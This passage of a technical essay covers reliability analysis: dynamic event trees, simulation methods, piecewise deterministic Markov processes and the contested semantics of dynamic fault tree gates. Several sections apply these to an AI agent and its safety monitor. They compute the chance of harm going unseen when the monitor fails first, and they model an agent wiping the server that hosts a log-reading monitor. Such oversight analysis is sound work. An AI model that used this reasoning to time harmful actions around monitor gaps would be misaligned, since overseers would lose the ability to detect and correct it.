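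Another option is to divide the delays into groups and use the average of each group. Hammond and Bickel cite a 1983 proof by Miller and Rice that this understates the spread. Splitting the engineer's delays into a faster and a slower half gives averages of 5.8 and 21.7 minutes. A tank that takes 25 minutes to overflow would never overflow in this tree, even though 13 per cent of the engineer's responses take longer than 25 minutes.

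The program can sometimes avoid the list altogether. It can let the level rise to overflow and only then split on whether the operator has already acted, using the full delay curve to get 0.306. This works if all that matters is whether the operator acts before or after the overflow. If an earlier action would change something else, such as whether the trip comes into play, the program needs the actual time of the action.

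### Sampling instead of branching

When there are too many branches to run, the program can start with the most probable ones and stop when it has covered nearly all the probability. *Models with large state spaces*, a tutorial on probabilistic programming, warns that a partial search of this kind can give an unrepresentative set of paths. For the tank that overflows after 15 minutes, the three most probable of the five branches cover 99.8 per cent of the probability, but none of them includes an overflow. If the program stops there, it can report only that the probability of overflow is at most 0.002, the amount left over. This upper limit is valid and happens to equal the right answer, but the search gives no information about how an overflow happens.

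The alternative is random sampling, or Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws one outcome at random wherever the tree would have split, and the estimate is the share of runs that end badly. Delays can take any value, so the analyst doesn't need to list them. But most runs are uneventful. Hodgson and colleagues explain that the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true probability p, is about 1/(Np) for N runs. Estimating a probability of 0.002 with a typical error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 50,000 runs, whereas the tree needed five. However, the formula doesn't contain the number of uncertain events, so adding more of them doesn't by itself require more runs.

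Splitting, a compromise between the two approaches, copies the runs that get close to the bad outcome. The copies start from the same state, and each then continues at random, whereas a dynamic event tree assigns each copy a different outcome. Kahn and Harris published the idea in 1951, for particles passing through nuclear shielding, and credited it to von Neumann.

For the tank that overflows after 15 minutes, the program might start 10,000 runs, of which about 100 would have a stuck valve. It makes ten copies of each of these, and about 200 of the resulting 1,000 overflow. The estimate is 200/(10,000 × 10), or 0.002. Its typical error is about 12 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for 10,000 ordinary runs. With several stages, the analyst has to choose where to copy and how many copies to make, and a poor choice can leave no runs or far too many. Hodgson and colleagues describe a variant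 in which the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of copies, because the program draws a fixed number of new runs at each stage from those that reached it.

Most of the remaining error comes from the valve, which sticks without warning, so the analyst has no earlier stage at which to copy the runs that are about to go wrong. Importance sampling handles this better. The analyst makes the valve stick in half of the runs instead of one in a hundred, and gives each of those runs a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. About a tenth of all runs then overflow, so the estimated probability of overflow is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.002 as before. About 900 runs are enough for a typical error of 10 per cent, but only because the analyst already knew that every overflow begins with a stuck valve.

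## The mathematics of failures that interact with a changing process, from the 1990s

In the fuel tank examples, the rising fuel level determined whether a late response caused a spill, but it didn't change how likely any part was to fail. In many machines, physical conditions do affect the chance of failure, because heat wears out electronics and pressure widens cracks. In the 1990s, Devooght and Smidts developed probabilistic dynamics, a theory from nuclear safety for systems in which the parts and the physical process affect each other.

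The model describes a system by its configuration i, a list of the parts that are on, off or broken, and by continuous variables x, such as temperature. While the configuration stays the same, x follows an ordinary differential equation, dx/dt = f_i(x). The system jumps between configurations, and the rate of each jump can depend on x.

### A fan and a controller

An electronic controller sits in a cabinet, which a fan keeps at 30°C. If the fan fails, the temperature climbs towards 70°C according to dx/dt = (70 − x)/2, with time in hours. It reaches 55°C after two hours and 68°C after six. The controller's hazard rate is 0.001 per hour at 30°C and increases by 0.0005 for each extra degree, up to 0.021 at 70°C. (All these numbers are invented.)

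If the fan fails at the start of a ten-hour job, the controller's hazard rate u hours later is 0.001 + 0.02(1 − e^(−u/2)). Adding this up over the job gives

∫₀¹⁰ [0.001 + 0.02(1 − e^(−u/2))] du = 0.1703,

so the controller fails with probability 1 − e^(−0.1703), or 0.157. An analyst who kept the rate at 0.001 would get 0.010.

Usually the fan works at the start. The table also covers this case, with a hazard rate of 0.01 per hour for the fan.

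| Event during the ten-hour job | Constant rate | Rate that depends on temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Controller fails, fan broken from the start | 0.010 | 0.157 |
| Controller fails, fan working at the start | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Fan and controller both fail, fan working at the start | 0.00095 | 0.0072 |

The second row changes by a factor of only 1.6, because the fan survives nine jobs out of ten. The third row is what an AND gate over the two parts would calculate, and the constant rate makes it wrong by a factor of 7.5. Feedback therefore matters most for the combinations of failures that fault trees are meant to find.

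### The balance equation

Let p_i(x, t) be the probability density of being in configuration i at the value x at time t, and let r_ij(x) be the rate of jumping from i to j. With one continuous variable, and jumps that leave x unchanged, the balance equation is

∂p_i/∂t = Σ_j r_ji(x) p_j − p_i Σ_j r_ij(x) − ∂[f_i(x) p_i]/∂x,

where the sums run over all the other configurations.

For a million identical cabinets, the equation describes how the number with a broken fan, a working controller and a temperature between 50 and 51°C changes over time. The first term adds cabinets whose fan has just failed at that temperature. The second removes cabinets whose controller has just failed. The third accounts for warming by removing cabinets that heat up past 51°C and adding those that arrive from below 50°C. Warming slows near 70°C, so the cabinets bunch together there. The equation has one such transport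 term for each continuous variable.

Bect (2008), in *A unifying formulation of the Fokker-Planck-Kolmogorov equation for general stochastic hybrid systems*, interprets the equation as conservation of probability. A jump removes probability from one configuration and adds the same amount to another, so the total stays at 1. He also shows that if nothing changes between jumps, the equation reduces to the usual one for a Markov chain. If there are no jumps, only the transport term is left. Annunziato, in *A finite difference method for Piecewise Deterministic Processes with memory*, identifies the resulting equation as the Liouville equation, which describes a deterministic system.

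### Three ways to approximate it

A Markov chain can also approximate the full equation. *Numerical methods for piecewise deterministic Markov processes with boundary* (Goudenège, 2018) divides the range of x into cells, treats each cell as a state of the chain, and calculates how much probability passes from each cell to the others in a short time.

Two cells are enough to approximate the cabinet with the broken fan closely. Treating the cabinet as either cool (30°C) or hot (70°C), with a switch from cool to hot at a rate of 0.5 per hour, gives a controller failure probability of 0.156, compared with the exact 0.157. The approximation is close because the hazard rate rises linearly with temperature and failures are fairly rare.

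The two-cell chain works much less well if the controller shuts down as soon as the cabinet reaches 60°C, which takes 2.77 hours. If an engineer replaces the fan after an exponentially distributed time with a mean of two hours, and we ignore other failures, the shutdown comes first with probability e^(−2.77/2), or 0.25. The chain has no separate state for 60°C, and if the analyst treats the switch to hot as the shutdown, the shutdown and repair rates are equal and the chain gives a probability of 0.5. A finer grid would reduce this error.

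A dynamic event tree instead follows one temperature curve along each branch. If the fan works at the start, a tree might have only three branches, in which the fan fails at hour 2.5, fails at hour 7.5 or survives the job. Weighting these by the chance of a fan failure in each half of the job gives 0.0160 for the controller, close to the exact 0.0162. Branching only at the end of each five-hour period would lower the result to 0.0129.

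Monte Carlo simulation follows one random history at a time. The program draws the time of the next jump, follows the differential equation until then, draws the new configuration, and repeats (Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues, 2019, *Application of the interacting particle system method to piecewise deterministic Markov processes*). To draw a failure time for the controller, the program can pick a random number between 0 and 1 and find when the controller's probability of survival has fallen to that number. If the number is 0.9 and the fan broke at the start, the controller fails at hour 6.9. At a constant failure rate of 0.001 per hour, the same number would give hour 105.

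### Piecewise deterministic Markov processes

The mathematician Mark Davis had already defined a broader class of models, piecewise deterministic Markov processes, in 1984. *Predictive maintenance for the heated hold-up tank* (de Saporta and Zhang, 2012) describes Devooght's models for nuclear applications as a subclass. "Piecewise deterministic" means that chance affects only when the jumps occur and where they lead, so anyone who knows the time and nature of every failure can reconstruct the tank's whole temperature curve.

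Some jumps occur at random and others are forced, as when a thermostat switches on a heater at a set temperature. The outcome of a forced jump can also be random. In one example by Chraibi and colleagues, a heater fails to start one time in a hundred when the thermostat signals it to.

The process is Markov only if the state includes both i and x, as *On the Hamiltonian structure of large deviations in stochastic hybrid systems* (2014) points out. We can't tell from a reading of 50°C whether the cabinet is heating up or cooling down unless we also know whether the fan is running.

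The state can also include a clock. In Annunziato's model the hazard rate depends on the time since the last jump, so the process has memory, but adding that time to x makes it Markov again. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the same method for a metal part that passes through dry, humid and salty surroundings, staying in each for a random time. Including the time spent in the current surroundings lets the model represent ageing, and a clock can also represent a repair that is more likely to be finished the longer somebody has been working on it.

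The standard test case is a heated tank with two inlet pumps and an outlet valve, any of which can get stuck on or off. These three parts determine the liquid level, which affects the temperature. The temperature in turn affects the parts' hazard rates, which are 80 times as high at 100°C as at 20°C. A control unit is meant to keep the level between 6 and 8 metres. In the version by de Saporta and Zhang, each attempt to correct the level has a 20 per cent chance of permanently disabling the control unit.

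They simulated 100,000 histories of up to 1,000 hours without maintenance. The tank overflowed in 55 per cent of them, ran dry in 17 per cent and overheated in 9 per cent. They then calculated when to stop the tank and replace its broken parts, and revised that date after every jump. With this rule, 0.02 per cent of histories ended in one of the three accidents. The best date varied so much between histories that using one average date for all of them would have been far from optimal. To find the best date, the maintenance crew would need to know the current level and temperature as well as which parts had failed.

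### The cost of more variables

The tank has two physical variables and a clock. Dividing each into 100 intervals gives a grid of a million cells. The parts and control unit can reach 74 configurations, so the program has to track 74 million probabilities. With ten continuous variables, the grid would need 10²⁰ cells for every configuration. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Continuous-Time Switching Dynamical Systems* (2022) notes that grid methods for equations of this kind are practical only with very few continuous variables.

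Random simulation doesn't need a grid, but it has trouble with rare failures. In *On the optimal importance process for piecewise deterministic Markov process*, Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues (2017) simulated a room with three heaters, where failure means that the room freezes. The probability of failure is 0.0000129. A million ordinary runs gave an estimate of 0.000004, while a thousand runs with importance sampling gave 0.0000128. They estimate that their method is about 7,000 times as efficient as ordinary simulation, but they recommend it only for systems simple enough that the analyst can list the kinds of failure beforehand. If the method leaves out one kind, the estimate can be too low and also look more precise than it is.

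Splitting, which copies the runs that get close to failure, did worse. In the 2019 tests with two heaters, the variance of its estimates was almost four times that of ordinary simulation. Usually nothing random happens for a while after the copying, so all the copies follow the same temperature curve. Chraibi and colleagues tried to correct this by calculating the common curve once and forcing the other copies to depart from it. This helped modestly with the heaters, but on a model of a dam the modified method was about forty times less efficient than ordinary simulation.

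### What x would be for an agent

For an AI agent, the configuration could include the agent's permissions, whether its monitor is running and whether an engineer is on call. These fit the theory well because they are few and change in jumps. An agent with read-only access has a hazard rate of zero for deleting records through that access, and the rate rises when somebody grants the agent write access.

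The rest of the state would go into x, including the files and databases the agent works on and its context, which is the text the model reads before choosing its next action. The length of the context behaves a little like a temperature, in that it grows with each step until it reaches a limit. Many agent programs then summarise or drop the older text, which is a forced jump.

The text in the context is much harder to handle. It can run to hundreds of thousands of words, and no known equation f_i describes how it changes. We can calculate the cabinet's temperature at hour six without running the cabinet, but to find out what an agent's context will contain at step 300, we generally have to run the agent for 300 steps. Even then, another run from the same start may go differently, because the model's choices are partly random.

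Grids would also fail because they rely on nearby values of x having similar hazard rates. Half a degree changes the controller's rate by only 0.00025 per hour, but removing the word "not" from an instruction can turn a forbidden action into a required one. Two contexts that differ by one word may therefore belong in different cells, and nobody knows in advance which words matter.

To estimate a hazard rate that depends on history, the analyst can replace the full context with a few measurements, such as the number of earlier errors or the steps since the last check, and estimate how the rate varies with them. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) takes this approach to conversations in which a user keeps challenging a model's correct answer. It defines the hazard as the chance of a first wrong answer in a particular round, given the dialogue so far, and relates it to measurements such as how far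 the meaning of the conversation has drifted.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler model for runs of up to 20 steps. Each step has its own baseline rate, which the experimental conditions and the type of model can raise or lower. Those inputs stay fixed throughout a run, so the model leaves out feedback, such as an agent's action at step 3 changing its rate at step 4.

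There is some evidence that agents do have feedback. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's own earlier errors, if left in its context, make further errors more likely. This resembles the loop in the cabinet, with errors in the context taking the place of heat. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped models go on for longer, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on older turns. The effect may not occur in every model, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a finding that it disappears when a model reasons at length before answering.

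To measure such a loop, researchers need to continue runs after the first error and record every later one. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability 0.01 at each step while its context is free of errors, and 0.03 once it contains one. Over 100 steps, its chance of making at least one error is 0.63, the same as for an agent whose error probability stays at 0.01, but its expected number of errors is 1.73 instead of 1. A study that stops each run at the first error would therefore find no difference between the two agents, however many runs it included. *Time-To-Inconsistency* counts only the first wrong answer, so its hazard model can't show whether one wrong answer makes the next more likely.

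## Gates that depend on order, and disputes over their meaning, 1990s to 2018

Dynamic fault trees were first developed for fault-tolerant computers, which carry spare processors and memory units so that they can keep running when one fails. The risk of failure in such a machine can depend on which part fails first and whether a spare is already in use. Engineers could describe this with a Markov chain, but Dugan and colleagues wrote in 1992 that constructing one was "tedious and error prone" for all but the simplest systems (quoted in Katoen, 2023, *Verification Conquers Fault Tree Analysis*). They added gates for the common patterns to fault trees, so that an engineer could draw a tree and a program could derive the chain from it. Junges (2015), in *Simplifying Dynamic Fault Trees by Graph Rewriting*, traces the idea to a 1990 paper by Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd.

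The *Fault Tree Handbook*, the standard manual for static trees, had already proposed a gate that depends on order. But Walker and Papadopoulos point out in *Qualitative Temporal Analysis* that the manual never defined the gate accurately. Later authors defined it in conflicting ways.

### Priority-AND and priority-OR

A priority-AND gate fails only if all its inputs fail in left-to-right order. For the agent and its monitor, the left input is the monitor's breakdown and the right input is the harmful change. If the harmful change comes first, the gate can no longer fail, a state engineers call fail-safe.

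Let λ be the monitor's hazard rate and μ the agent's. The calculation is an integral like the one for the battery and the power cut. The harmful change comes at time s with probability density μe^(−μs), and the monitor has already broken down by then with probability 1 − e^(−λs), so

P(t) = ∫₀ᵗ μe^(−μs)(1 − e^(−λs)) ds = 1 − e^(−μt) − [μ/(λ + μ)](1 − e^(−(λ+μ)t)).

If the rates are equal, this simplifies to ½(1 − e^(−λt))², which is half the result for an AND gate. The probability of unseen harm in the ten-hour job therefore falls from 0.0091 to 0.0045.

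The priority-AND gate's failure probability is also roughly half the AND gate's when the rates are unequal, as long as both events are unlikely during the job. If the monitor breaks down three times as often, at 0.03 per hour, the AND gate gives 0.0247 and the priority-AND gate 0.0127, which is 52 per cent as much. Only over very long periods does the share approach λ/(λ + μ), here 75 per cent. In the remaining cases the gate never fails, even though both parts eventually do. In an example by Junges, the left part has a rate of 1 and the right part a rate of 2, so the gate never fails in two cases out of three and its mean time to failure is infinite.

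A priority-OR gate fails if its leftmost input fails before any of the others, whether or not the others ever fail. Suppose an agent can get stuck in a loop that keeps placing the same order, but a crash would stop it for good. The loop is the left input and the crash is the right. If both have a hazard rate of 0.01 per hour, the gate fails within ten hours with probability 0.0906, slightly less than the 0.0952 for the loop alone. Junges has a similar example, in which a device with a broken network link floods a shared data line, but only if its processor is still working.

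Moving an order-dependent gate within a fault tree can change the tree's meaning. Suppose the agent might delete customer records or email them to a stranger. An analyst could join both harms with an OR gate and use its output as the right-hand input of a single priority-AND gate, or draw a separate priority-AND gate for each harm and join those with an OR gate. The two trees would be equivalent with plain AND gates, but Junges describes it as a common mistake to assume that they are also equivalent with priority-AND gates.

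Suppose the agent deletes the records while the monitor is working, the monitor then breaks down, and the agent sends the email. The single priority-AND gate is already fail-safe by the time the email is sent, because one harm came before the breakdown. The tree with two gates correctly counts the email as unseen. If each of the three events has a rate of 0.01 per hour, the two trees give probabilities of 0.0085 and 0.0088 for a ten-hour job, a difference that hardly matters. For a hundred-hour job, they give 0.23 and 0.32.

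### Spare gates

A spare gate replaces a failed part with a standby part and fails when no working part is left. Suppose a company has a main monitor and a backup, each with a hazard rate of 0.01 per hour when in use. A hot backup runs all the time and is as likely to fail as the main monitor. A cold backup is switched off and can't fail until it comes into use. A warm backup can fail on standby, but at some fraction of the full rate.

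| Backup | Hazard rate on standby | Probability of losing both monitors in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0.01 per hour | 0.0091 |
| Warm | 0.005 per hour | 0.0069 |
| Cold | 0 | 0.0047 |

The cold backup looks best if the handover is instant and always works, as the gate assumes. If the handover fails one time in five, the probability of losing both monitors rises from 0.0047 to 0.023. Most of the risk then comes from the handover, and only a very reliable handover would justify keeping the backup switched off.

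In *One Net Fits All*, Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2018) explain spare gates using a motorbike with one spare wheel. The front and rear wheels each have a spare gate, and both gates list the same spare. When the front wheel fails, its gate claims the spare, which means the other gate can't use it. Activation follows, raising the spare's hazard rate from its standby value to that of a wheel on the road. If the rear wheel then fails, its gate has no spare to claim, so the gate fails and the motorbike stops. A spare that goes flat before it is needed has no immediate effect, but the next puncture stops the motorbike.

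Claiming affects the probability of failure when agents share a backup. If two agents each have their own monitor and their own cold backup, the probability that at least one of them loses all monitoring within ten hours is 0.009. If they share a single cold backup, it is 0.018. The second figure assumes that the backup can serve only one agent at a time, which is true of a spare wheel but often not of software. Junges and colleagues leave it to future work to model spares that several gates can use at once, so an analyst with a backup monitor of this kind would have to model it some other way.

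A spare can also be a whole subsystem with spares of its own. Junges and colleagues describe a main radio and a backup radio whose power units share a spare battery. Suppose the backup radio's power adaptor fails while the radio is idle. Under early claiming, the idle radio takes the battery immediately, so the main radio can no longer use it. Under late claiming, the backup radio takes the battery only when it comes into use. Early claiming would be a poor model of a company whose idle backup agent shares an on-call engineer with the main agent, unless the company reserves the engineer for an agent that isn't running. Late claiming seems more natural there, but Junges and colleagues find that existing definitions support it poorly. For example, a definition would have to specify whether an idle radio with no power left has already failed or fails only when it is needed.

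### Dependencies and enforced sequences

In a functional dependency, one failure causes others. If a monitor and its alert channel both log in through the same server, the server's failure is the trigger and the failures of the other two are dependent events. The dependency has no output of its own, so it affects the top event only through the failures it causes. A probabilistic dependency causes those failures only with a given probability, and could represent the unreliable handover to a backup monitor.

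*A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (Monti, D'Argenio and Budde, 2019) uses a milder version, in which the dependent parts become inaccessible until somebody repairs the trigger. This fits the login server better, because the monitor itself is undamaged. The original version is right for a server whose failure destroys the monitor's files.

A sequence enforcer allows events to occur only in order from left to right. An agent can't leak a password before it has read the file that contains it, so an analyst can put the two events under a sequence enforcer, with reading on the left. A priority-AND gate allows the events to occur in either order, but only one order triggers it. An international standard mentions the enforcer only as an alternative to the priority-AND gate. Junges considers this description potentially misleading.

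With an enforcer for the agent and its monitor, the agent couldn't do harm while the monitor was working, so the time until it did harm would be counted only from when the monitor broke down. The probability of failure over ten hours is nearly the same either way, at 0.0047 with an AND gate and an enforcer and 0.0045 with a priority-AND gate. Over a hundred hours, the probabilities are 0.26 and 0.20. If the job never ended, they would be 1 and 0.5.

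### One failure that triggers a gate or disables it

The definitions so far don't cover ties. *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis using an Integration of Theorem Proving* (Elderhalli, Hasan and colleagues, 2017) assumes that two independent failures with continuous distributions, such as the exponential, can't happen at exactly the same time. But ties still occur in trees, because one event can feed several gates and one trigger can make several parts fail at once.

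Monti and colleagues found at least four ways of handling a tie at a priority-AND gate, when its inputs fail at the same time. Some authors forbid trees in which ties can happen, and some leave the result open. Others require the inputs to fail in strict left-to-right order, so a tie doesn't make the gate fail. Monti and colleagues let the gate fail on a tie, as do Elderhalli and colleagues. Junges and colleagues allow either, and call the gate inclusive if it accepts ties and exclusive if it rejects them. Schilling's *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis* avoids the choice by using a separate operator for simultaneous events.

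Even an inclusive gate can be ambiguous. Suppose the monitor runs on the same server as the customer records, and the harmful change is that the agent wipes this server. The left input of the priority-AND gate is now an OR gate, "monitor down", which fails if the monitor breaks down by itself or if the agent wipes the server. The right input is the wipe. Assume that the monitor is working when the agent wipes the server. The result depends on which gate the program updates first:

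1. If it updates the OR gate first, "monitor down" becomes true at the same time as the wipe. The inclusive gate accepts the tie and fails, so the wipe counts as unseen harm.
2. If it updates the priority-AND gate first, the right input has failed and the left one hasn't. The gate becomes fail-safe. The program then updates the OR gate, but this no longer makes any difference.

Katoen reports that two programs give different failure probabilities for a tree of this shape. The event shared by both gates has a rate of 0.5, and the other event has a rate of 0.1. Over one unit of time, Storm, a general-purpose program for checking probabilistic models, gives a failure probability of 0.3935, while DFTCalc, a program built for dynamic fault trees, gives 0.0175. The higher figure is the probability that the shared event happens at all, and the lower is the probability that it happens after the other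 event. For the wiped server, with both rates at 0.01 per hour over ten hours, the figures are 0.095 and 0.0045.

Either figure could be right for a real monitor. If the monitor inspects each command before it runs, the alert goes out before the wipe and 0.0045 is correct. If the monitor reads a log of commands that have already run, the wipe destroys it before it can raise an alert, and 0.095 is correct. The tree doesn't show which kind of monitor it is, so the program's built-in rule determines which figure the analyst gets, probably without the analyst noticing.

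The analyst could also draw the wipe as the trigger of a dependency that brings down the monitor. The result then depends on whether the program passes the failure through the dependency before or after it updates the gates. According to Junges and colleagues, Storm updates lower gates before higher ones but handles dependencies last. By those rules, Storm would give 0.095 for the tree with the OR gate and 0.0045 for the tree with the dependency. Galileo, an earlier program from Dugan's group, handles dependencies first according to its published rules, so it would give 0.095 for both trees with an inclusive gate.

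Some dynamic fault trees are paradoxical. For example, an exclusive priority-OR gate might fail if the agent does harm strictly before an alarm sounds, and the gate's failure might instantly set off that alarm. The alarm would then sound at the same moment as the harm, so the harm didn't come strictly before it, the gate hasn't failed, and nothing has set off the alarm. Junges and colleagues exclude such trees as ill-formed. That seems right, because a real alarm sounds slightly after the event that causes it, and adding this delay to the tree removes the contradiction.

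### Contested spares

A single trigger can also leave two gates needing the same spare, which Junges and colleagues call a spare race. Suppose one agent handles a company's payments and another writes its newsletter. Both agents' monitors run on the same server, which fails, and there is only one backup monitor. Without a monitor, the payments agent has a 0.02 chance of doing unseen harm before the end of the day, and the newsletter agent has a 0.0002 chance.

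Under some definitions, the backup goes to either agent with equal probability, which makes the probability of harm 0.0101. Others don't specify which agent gets it, so the program can report only a range, from 0.0002 if the payments agent gets the backup to 0.02 if the newsletter agent does. Boudali, Crouzen and Stoelinga (2010), in *A Rigorous, Compositional, and Extensible Framework for Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis*, argue that because some trees allow several interpretations, an analyst can't always turn a tree into a single Markov chain. A range is less convenient than one number, but it reflects the uncertainty when nobody knows how the backup is assigned. It also gives the company a reason to make a rule for assigning it. Monti and colleagues let the analyst attach such a rule to each spare.

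The race also affects a priority-AND gate placed above the two spare gates. If the left spare gate loses, it fails first, and the priority-AND gate can still fail later. If the right one loses, the priority-AND gate becomes permanently fail-safe.

Junges describes a case with three gates. Two of them need the same spare, and the one that doesn't get it fails. That failure causes a part under the third gate to fail, so the third gate needs the spare too. If all this happens instantly, the three gates need the spare at the same moment, and the third could get it. The earlier gate would then have failed because the third gate took the spare, and the third gate would have needed the spare because the earlier gate failed. A definition therefore has to respect cause and effect even among simultaneous events.

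### One net for five meanings

These disputes arose partly from the gates' history. *Fault Trees and Reliability Engineering*, a summary on Junges's website, explains that researchers developed the gates independently and defined each one by itself, so combining them often has odd results.

Junges and colleagues compared five definitions by translating them all into one Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark what has failed and transitions move the tokens. If two transitions could fire at the same moment, the one with the higher priority fires first. If the OR gate in the wiped-server tree has a higher priority than the priority-AND gate above it, the wipe counts as unseen harm. If the two have equal priority, either can fire first, so the wipe may or may not count as unseen harm. Dependencies act first if they have a higher priority than all the gates, and last if they have a lower one.

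One other setting covers cases where components compete for the same spare. The analyst can put the competing transitions in one group, so that one is chosen at random, or in separate groups, which leaves the choice undetermined. The drawing of the net is the same under every setting, and three choices are enough to tell all five definitions apart.

| Definition | Order in which gates react | When dependencies act | Contested spares |
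|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | Lower gates first | Before the gates | Random |
| DFTCalc | Any order | In any order with the gates | Undetermined |
| Storm | Lower gates first | After the gates | Undetermined |
| Earlier Petri net (2005) | Any order | In any order with the gates | Random |
| New Petri net (2018) | Lower gates first where order matters | Before the gates | Undetermined |

DFTCalc's rule allows both results for Katoen's tree, so the true range is 0.0175 to 0.3935, and he reports the lower end. An analyst who saw only that figure would be badly misled if the monitor reads logs.

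The definitions also cover different gates. In the 2018 comparison, only the new net and the definition behind Storm include priority-OR gates and probabilistic dependencies, and the definition behind Galileo doesn't allow a spare to be a subsystem. Junges and colleagues also note that an algorithm that supposedly follows Galileo's definition gives different results from that definition when a gate triggers a dependency.

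They call their own definition presumably more intuitive, and for the wiped server it has the advantage of treating both drawings alike. But the analyst can't use it to determine whether the monitor reads commands before or after they run. Like the other four definitions in this comparison, it also leaves out repair. Suppose the agent deletes some records, the engineer sees the alert and restores them, the monitor breaks down, and the agent deletes the records again. Without repair, a priority-AND gate becomes fail-safe after the first deletion, meaning it can no longer fail, so the second deletion has no effect on it. In the trees of Monti and colleagues, restoring the records resets the gate, so it can still fail. Long agent jobs with frequent restarts would need a definition that allows such resets.

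### Timestamps and coarse logs

How much these disputes matter for an agent depends partly on its logs. If every event has a timestamp accurate to a millisecond, two independent events will almost never share one. The choice between an inclusive and an exclusive priority-AND gate then makes practically no difference, unless a common cause triggers both events at once.

For a common cause such as the wiped server, precise timestamps can settle which definition fits by showing, for example, that the alert went out 300 milliseconds before the monitor stopped. The analyst can then replace the single event with two, "agent sends the command" and "monitor stops", with a delay in between. This removes the tie that the programs treat differently. The recorded order could be wrong, however, if the alert service and the server use separate clocks that differ by half a second.

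Coarse logs create ties between unrelated events. Suppose the company's log records only the hour of each event. As with a static tree split into one-hour intervals, this leaves the order unknown for about a tenth of the 0.0091. An exclusive gate counts none of these cases and gives 0.0041, while an inclusive gate counts all of them and gives 0.0050. The correct figure is 0.0045. If the log has only one entry for the whole job, the exclusive gate gives 0 and the inclusive gate gives 0.0091. An analyst with a coarse log should report both results, because the difference between them comes entirely from the missing times.

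The gate that Monti and colleagues define fails on a tie only if the two failures happen at exactly the same time. That test is sensible in a simulation, where exact times are available. With the hourly log, the gate would treat a harmful change at 14:05 and a monitor breakdown at 14:55 as simultaneous and count a harm that the monitor had reported.

Coarse logs also make dependencies harder to identify. If the log shows only that the monitor and the alert channel both went down between two and three o'clock, the login server may have brought down both, or they may have failed separately. An analyst who always assumes a common cause will overestimate how often the server brings down both.

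When two agents need the same spare, such as a backup monitor, even a precise log records only which agent got it last time. Unless the company has a fixed rule for assigning it, the other agent may get it next time.

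## Computing the probabilities, 1990s to 2025

After drawing a dynamic fault tree and defining its gates, an analyst needs a program to calculate the probability of the top event. The program can turn the tree into a Markov chain and solve it, which gives a precise answer but can require an enormous number of states. Or it can simulate random histories and count the failures, which takes little memory but requires a great many runs if failures are rare.

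### Solving a spare gate

The chain for a cold backup monitor is small enough to solve by hand. It has three states: the main monitor is in use, the backup is in use, or both have broken down. A monitor in use has a hazard rate of λ, and a cold backup can't fail before it comes into use, so the chain makes both moves at rate λ. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the three states at time t, then

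dp₀/dt = −λp₀, dp₁/dt = λp₀ − λp₁, dp₂/dt = λp₁.

The equation for p₀ gives p₀ = e^(−λt), and putting this into the equation for p₁ gives p₁ = λt·e^(−λt). The three probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of losing both monitors is

p₂ = 1 − e^(−λt)(1 + λt).

With a rate of 0.01 per hour and a ten-hour job, λt is 0.1, which gives the earlier figure of 0.0047. A hot backup changes only the rate of the first move, which becomes 2λ because either monitor may break down first. The solution is then (1 − e^(−λt))², or 0.0091.

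### Why there are so many states

A cold spare can fail in only one order, which keeps its chain short. If any event can come first and the program records the complete order, the number of states grows very fast. Ten events have 1,024 subsets, but there are 10!/(10 − k)! possible sequences of k different events, and summing these for k from 0 to 10 gives 9,864,101 states. An eleventh event raises the total to more than 108 million.

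Few trees require tracking the complete order of failures. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* that Storm builds only the part of the chain that matters for the top event. For example, once an agent has done harm under a working monitor, the priority-AND gate can never fail, so the program can merge all later states into one. Storm also uses symmetry to reduce the number of states. If ten identical monitors run at once and only the number still working matters, 11 states are enough.

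Another approach is to simplify the tree before building the chain. Elderhalli and colleagues do this with algebraic rules and use a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the shorter tree is equivalent to the original. Without this check, a mistake in the simplification could lead to the wrong probability. On five test trees, the simplified versions had up to six times fewer states, and Storm solved them up to 133,000 times faster.

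If the chain is still too large, Storm can build only part of it and calculate a lower and an upper bound on the failure probability. It gets the lower bound by assuming that none of the unexplored states leads to failure, and the upper bound by assuming that all of them do. Suppose ten independent events each have a probability of 0.01 during a job, and Storm explores only histories with up to two events. That takes 101 states. Three or more events occur in 0.011 per cent of jobs, so the bounds are at most 0.00011 apart. Including a third event takes 821 states and narrows the gap to at most 0.000002. That is precise enough if the failure probability is 0.005, but if it were one in ten million, Storm would have to explore more states.

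### Solving the tree in pieces

Modularization avoids building a chain for the static parts of the tree. According to Basgöze and colleagues, Gulati and Dugan proposed it in 1997. It works as follows:

1. Find the modules, which are parts of the tree that share nothing with the rest.
2. Turn each module that contains a dynamic gate into a Markov chain, and calculate its probability of failure by the time of interest.
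3. Replace the module with a single basic event that has this probability.
4. Solve the remaining static tree with a binary decision diagram.

A binary decision diagram is a flow chart that branches on one basic event at a time. Each event has one exit for "failed" and one for "working", and paths merge wherever the rest of the calculation is the same. No path includes the same event twice, so the diagram gives the right answer even when an event appears in several places in the tree.

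Suppose a company misses a harmful change if both its monitors fail, or if its alert channel and the engineer's phone both fail. One monitor is a cold spare for the other, and the probability that both fail is 0.0047. The alert channel fails with probability 0.02 and the phone with probability 0.05. The diagram branches first on whether both monitors have failed. If they have, the company misses the change. If not, the diagram branches on the alert channel and, if that has failed, on the phone. The probability of missing the change is therefore 0.0047 + (0.9953 × 0.02 × 0.05), or about 0.0057. The program only has to build a three-state chain for the monitors, whereas a chain for the whole tree would need 12 states.

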